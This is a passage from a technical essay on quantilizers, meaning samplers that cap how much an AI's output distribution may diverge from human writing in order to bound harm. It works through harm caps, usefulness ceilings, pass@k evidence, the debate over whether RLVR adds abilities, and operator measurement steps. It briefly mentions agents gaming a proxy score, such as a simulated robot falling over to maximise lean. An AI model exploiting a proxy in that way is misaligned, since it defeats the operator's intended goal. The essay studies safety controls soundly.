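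His own remedy puts the limit on training. Differentially private training adds randomness so that including or removing one item changes the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most about e^ε. Since the limit applies to the model itself, it covers everything a user later does with it, over any number of prompts. If no protected work contributes to more than one training item, the probability of copying is at most roughly

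e^ε · β · N,

where N is the number of protected works behind the data and β is the user's chance of copying a work by accident with a model that never trained on it. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, the factor in front of β is about 30 million, so Cohen considers the result mostly theoretical. It also can't be applied directly to harmful advice, because no single training item is the source of a bad recommendation.

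### A reply of 20 tokens and one of 1,000

Suppose an operator tolerates one harmful reply in 10,000 and has 300,000 clean replies from pharmacists at each length. Then b is at most one in 100,000, and C can be 10. Suppose also that the learned base overestimates the human probability of each token by at most 1%, and that the system returns the best of five drafts.

For 20 tokens, the base's error is at most a factor of 1.01²⁰, or 1.22, so the multiple is 5 × 1.22 = 6.1 and the guarantee holds by a wide margin. For 1,000 tokens, the same base may be wrong by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, which raises the multiple to about 105,000 and the bound to 1.05. The sampler is as strict as before, but the bound is now vacuous because it exceeds 1.

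Comparing meanings may give a usable multiple for the longer reply. Suppose the operator can show that the base never overestimates a meaning's probability by more than a factor of 2, and that no wording does more than 1.5 times the average harm of its meaning. Choosing the best of three drafts contributes a factor of 3, so the multiple is 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9.

| | 20 tokens, exact texts | 1,000 tokens, exact texts | 1,000 tokens, meanings |
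|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among drafts | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Error of the learned base | 1.22 | 21,000 | 2 |
| Unequal harm of wordings | none | none | 1.5 |
| Multiple | 6.1 | 105,000 | 9 |
| Cap on harmful replies | 6 in 100,000 | vacuous | 9 in 100,000 |

The last column depends on two numbers, 2 and 1.5, that nobody can compute from token probabilities. The operator would have to justify the 2 with samples of human and model replies, which can refute it but not prove it, and the 1.5 with experiments on readers. The shorter reply requires no assumption about wording, but its 1% error per token is just as hard to prove.

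If the harm depends on a whole conversation of four 20-token replies, and the baseline for that conversation is the same, using best-of-5 for every reply gives a multiple of about 1,400 and a cap of 1.4%. The operator can return to the tolerance by choosing among four drafts for one reply and sending plain draws for the other three. The multiple is then 4 × 1.01⁸⁰, or about 8.9.

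## Measuring the usefulness given up

The inequality that caps harm also caps usefulness. If h(y) measures how good a text is instead of how harmful, the same proof shows that the AI's average is at most C times the human average. For the proxy score there is a sharper limit. No system within C outscores the quantilizer, so the expected score is at most the average of the top 1/C of base texts. If scores follow a bell curve, the ceiling rises slowly:

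| C | Ceiling, in standard deviations above the human mean | Best-of-C | Share of base texts below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.76 | 1.54 | 96% |
| 100 | 2.67 | 2.51 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.37 | 3.24 | 99.96% |

Going from C = 10 to C = 100 multiplies the harm cap by ten and adds 0.91 standard deviations to the ceiling. Going from C = 100 to C = 1,000 adds only 0.70. The gain in true usefulness is smaller if the score is an imperfect measure of it. For example, if score and usefulness both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, the ceilings for C = 10, 100 and 1,000 become 0.88, 1.33 and 1.68.

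If a task is either solved or not, and a fraction s of base texts solve it, a system within the limit solves it with probability at most C · s. At C = 100, the system therefore produces a solution that people would write one time in a million at most one time in 10,000, however good the score is. With a perfect score, a quantilizer reaches this maximum, and best-of-n with n = C reaches at least about 63% of it. For example, when s = 1% and C = 100, the quantilizer always succeeds, while best-of-100 succeeds 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

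### A few bits of choice

One objection to quantilizers is that they amount to ordinary optimizers with a very short output. Suppose C = 1,024 and a fixed random-number generator produces a long numbered list of draws from the base. About one entry in 1,024 belongs to the top 1/1,024, so an optimizer can match the quantilizer by giving the number of a good entry, which takes about ten bits. Conversely, if the base consists of random strings of instructions, any plan that takes ten bits to describe turns up about once in 1,024 draws, so a quantilizer with C of about 1,024 does at least as well as the best ten-bit plan. The two systems are equally capable, apart from a constant number of bits. The objector concluded that quantilizers add nothing to the older idea of restricting an AI's output, which MIRI had found unsatisfactory.

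The second half of the argument, however, assumes a random base. Random motor commands only make a robot twitch, so a quantilizer would need an enormous C to make one fetch coffee. But if people who steer the robot by remote control succeed half the time, their best quarter of attempts is very good, and picking from it takes C = 4, or two bits. The quantilizer's output is then equivalent to that of a human imitator given two bits of advice by an optimizer. The same view seems right for text. With C = 100, optimization determines fewer than seven of the 400 bits in an ordinary reply, and the base supplies the rest. The equivalence covers only the output. A powerful search for the best two bits could still have side effects on the computer that runs it, and a limit on text doesn't restrict those.

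Counting the bits a task needs is a quick test of whether it fits within the limit. A system needs about log₂(1/s) bits to succeed reliably at a task the base does with probability s. This is two bits if s is one in four and about twenty if s is one in a million.

Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, objects to the amount of computing power these bits require. Best-of-n must generate twice as many drafts for each extra bit, so ten bits take about a thousand drafts. He thinks the same computing power would probably be better used to train a bigger model for longer. He also notes that a model of a good person is very unlikely to take over the world and just as unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, since both are rare in the base.

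A commenter answered that a developer could train a student model on the filtered drafts and so pay for the sampling only once. This would address the cost, but nothing caps the student's density ratio, so the operator would still need to filter its output. Another commenter suggested feeding the system's outputs back into its training, so that its model of a fairly good biologist improves over time. Jermyn wasn't reassured, because a gradual path could also lead from an average person to a dangerous model. His concern is reasonable, since three rounds of selection at C = 10 allow a ratio of 1,000 relative to the original human writing. His point about cost is weaker when C is small, since many operators could afford ten drafts of a short reply.

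### The first experiments

Carey ran the first substantial test of how much usefulness quantilizing keeps. His agents learned from 901 human attempts at driving a car out of a valley, 3,835 at making a simulated robot hop and 380 at pinball. The car's score was how far right it went, and the robot's was how far it leaned forward, which an agent could maximise by falling over. He compared plain imitation with quantilizers at C = 2, 4, 10 and 100, with five training runs each.

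The only clear gain over imitation came in the hopping task at C = 100, and smaller multiples made little difference in that task. Carey overstates this result in the abstract by saying that quantilization outperforms the baselines. In pinball, a larger multiple didn't even raise the proxy score consistently.

A shortage of data may explain part of this. Carey trained each quantilizer to imitate the best attempts, and the top 1% is about 38 attempts for the hopper, nine for the car and four for pinball. A language model can generate as many drafts as the operator can pay for, so these 2019 results are mostly of historical interest.

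### What more attempts buy

Better evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Best-of-k with a perfect checker succeeds equally often, so a pass@k curve is also a curve of success against the multiple. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, drew 256 answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small base model for mathematics. The three tests below run from easiest to hardest:

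| Attempts (k) | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 28.5% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 47.5% | 16.0% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 61.4% | 26.4% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 78.5% | 53.3% |

The first few attempts help most. On OlympiadBench, the share of unsolved problems falls from 71.5% with one attempt to 38.6% with 16 and 21.5% with 256, so each sixteenfold increase solves a little under half of the remaining problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains this pattern. A single problem's failure rate shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but a test mixes easy and hard problems, and their average failure rate shrinks only as a power of the number of attempts. At the OlympiadBench rate, halving the failures takes about 27 times as many attempts. Some problems may be unsolvable for the model with any number of attempts.

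The researchers sampled from the model at a temperature of 0.6 and dropped the least likely tokens. The model with those settings is the base, so the values of k are multiples relative to it, not to human writing or the model's unadjusted probabilities.

A better base model raises the whole curve without raising C. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that extra attempts also help more on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, when a model has had more training. Improving the base model may be a safer way to gain usefulness than loosening the limit, provided the better model still writes as people do.

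### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers usually improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A capped sampler could recover much of the benefit if RLVR only raises the probability of answers the base model already gives, but with a small C it probably couldn't reproduce any new abilities that RLVR creates.

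*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and RL-trained models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more when both were given enough attempts. With 128 attempts, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the Minerva mathematics test than its trained version. On another test, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

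Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard school problems that it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model is weaker. They found that the base model gave a high average probability per token to the trained model's answers to two problems, but the probability ratio over a whole text can be large even when this average is high.

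The tests by Chen and colleagues allow a rough conversion into multiples. After training with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the model solved 39.6% of OlympiadBench problems on the first attempt. The base model solved 38.5% within two attempts and 47.5% within four. Results were similar on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. On average, then, RLVR raised first-attempt success about as much as using a perfect checker to choose among two to four of the base model's drafts. The trained model itself isn't necessarily within a ratio of four, since training may have made particular texts vastly more likely.

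Critics of Yue and colleagues argue that a fall in the total number of problems solved can hide real gains. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model's success rate with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Their full method, which concentrates training on such problems, raised that rate from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of three problems out of 30, but only matched the base model on OlympiadBench. By the rule of three, a problem with no success in 256 attempts can still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, so some of the newly solved problems may have been within reach at C = 100.

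*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to the measure and proposes counting an answer only if the reasoning behind it is also correct. But in *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) again found that more questions lose a verified solution during training than gain one. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved but describes a rough consensus that RL mostly sharpens what a base model can already do, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

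Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR builds new abilities by making the steps of a task reliable enough to combine. If a problem has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model solves it 35% of the time. Whether this is called a new ability or a higher probability for an old answer, the success rate has risen by a factor of about 357, and a system with C = 10 could succeed only about 1% of the time.

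Experiments on combined problems suggest that such gains are real but uneven. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models also solved larger problems and problems with unfamiliar structures, though they remained weak on some structures. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after RL on single problems. But *OMEGA* (2025) found that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy, even after RL had improved the separate skills.

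A plausible reason is that RLVR has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and claims that a suitable sequence of training problems gets around it. Learning from a stronger model also gets around it. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning clearly beat its base model, however many attempts the two were allowed. An operator who limits the ratio to the original base model should expect to lose more of these gains than of the gains from ordinary RLVR.

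### Better answers from an untuned model

A sampler can also improve a base model's reasoning without further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raises the probability of each whole text to the fourth power and rescales, which favours texts that are already likely under the base model. Computing the rescaling directly is infeasible, so the method approximates it. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after that position and compares the two versions' probabilities to decide whether to keep the new one. It does this ten times before writing the next block.

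| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling nearly matched RL on mathematics, the subject of the RL training, and beat it on programming. The last row makes power sampling look better than it is, because RL had made that model worse than its base. Lowering the temperature accounts for most of the gain in each row. Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later work, such as *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), tries to use these extra tokens better by rewriting from places where the model was unsure of the next token. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) varies the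 exponent.

Sampling from a power of the base model's distribution does not keep the density ratio small. Suppose a text consists of 200 independent choices, each between options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If texts are sampled in proportion to the fourth power of their base probability, the text that takes the likelier option every time becomes about 1.4 billion times as likely as under the base model and makes up 97% of the output. An operator who wants the harm bound could instead draw ten texts from the base model and return the one with the highest average probability per token. This would keep the ratio within ten, though the gain in accuracy would probably be smaller.

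Models tuned on people's preferences show the opposite pattern. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) prove that in large samples from the ideal model under a KL penalty of strength β, the average log-probability under the base model falls linearly as the average score rises. With β = 0.1, a sample whose average score is 0.1 higher has texts typically about 2.7 times less likely under the base model. They also report the trade-off in openly available tuned models.

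Both methods move away from the base, one towards the texts most likely under it and the other towards less likely ones. A text's probability under the base is therefore a poor guide to its ratio.

### Which uses survive a small multiple

How much a limit costs depends mainly on how often people would write a good answer. The table gives the smallest multiple that allows a 90% success rate, assuming a perfect score:

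| Task | Success rate in the base | Multiple needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among four options where people guess | 25% | 3.6 |
| Giving an answer that half of pharmacists would give | 50% | 1.8 |
| Writing a program with 20 decisions, each 95% likely to be right | 36% | 2.5 |
| Writing a program with 200 such decisions | 0.0035% | about 26,000 |
| Writing a proof that one expert in a million would find | 0.0001% | 900,000 |

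Short answers and choices among options lose little usefulness under the limit, because a good reply is seldom very rare in human writing. Ordinary drafts, such as a letter or a summary, also lose little. They have no single correct text, and a typical output at C = 10 can be better than about 96% of what people write. If the operator has chosen competent professionals as the baseline, output of that quality may be all a user wants.

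Long programs are hard to produce within the limit because small chances of error multiply. Splitting the work into parts doesn't help when the harm depends on the whole program. If the 200 decisions come in ten parts of 20, each part needs a factor of about 2.8 to be right every time, and ten such factors multiply to about 28,500. The mathematics results from 2026 show a similar decline with difficulty. At C = 16, the small Qwen model can solve about nine in ten MATH-500 problems but only about a quarter of those from AIME 2025. Both sets consist of competition problems with known answers, so new proofs should be much harder to find within the limit.

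A stronger model doesn't restore the uses that the limit takes away. Suppose an RL-trained model finds a certain proof half the time, while only one mathematician in a million would write it. Using that model as the learned base would overestimate the human probability by a factor of 500,000. With C = 100 relative to people, the system may return the proof at most once in 10,000 replies, even though the underlying model could find it half the time.

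The operator could choose a more capable baseline, such as specialists who have worked on the problem for a year, but would then need samples of what they write. For a formal proof, a different safeguard may be better. A program can check every step, and the operator can release only the verdict and the statement of the theorem.

### Plotting success against the multiple

Published tests can't tell an operator how much a particular product will lose. The operator can measure this as follows:

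1. Collect several hundred real prompts and decide what counts as success. Judge success separately from the proxy score, or replies that exploit the score will look like good ones.
2. Draw N drafts for each prompt from the base, with the settings that the product will use. Record each draft's score and whether it succeeds.
3. For each C, compute the ceiling, which is the average over prompts of the smaller of 1 and C times the prompt's success rate.
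4. Compute how often the actual sampler would succeed at that C.
5. Plot both curves with C on a logarithmic scale. Mark the largest C that the harm budget allows, and add the success rate of the best system available without the limit.

For best-of-k, step 4 needs no new drafts. Rank a prompt's N drafts from the lowest score (1) to the highest (N). If k of them are chosen at random, the draft with rank j is the best with probability

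(j−1 choose k−1) / (N choose k).

With four drafts and k = 2, the top draft is chosen with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 1/6. Adding up these probabilities for the successful drafts gives the success rate for that prompt.

N should be at least as large as the largest C on the plot. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n drafts per prompt can't determine the success rate when k is larger than n, even with unlimited prompts. Suppose a model always solves half the prompts and fails the other half in all eight attempts. If its success rate on the failed prompts is zero, it will still solve 50% with a thousand attempts. If the rate is one in a thousand, it will solve about 82%. These cases look almost the same after eight attempts. Extending the curve as a straight line on logarithmic axes is common but predicts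 badly. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several reasons, including that a power law may appear only at large k.

The gaps between the curves suggest what to fix. Suppose that at C = 10 the ceiling is 85%, best-of-10 with the real score succeeds on 62% of prompts, and an unrestricted tuned model succeeds on 75%. The limit as implemented lowers the success rate by 13 percentage points. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on the 62% is about four points, so the loss is probably real. Because the ceiling is above 75%, a better score could recover the whole loss without increasing C. If the ceiling were 65%, no score could raise success above that, and the operator would have to find a better base, accept a higher harm cap or do without the remaining ten points.
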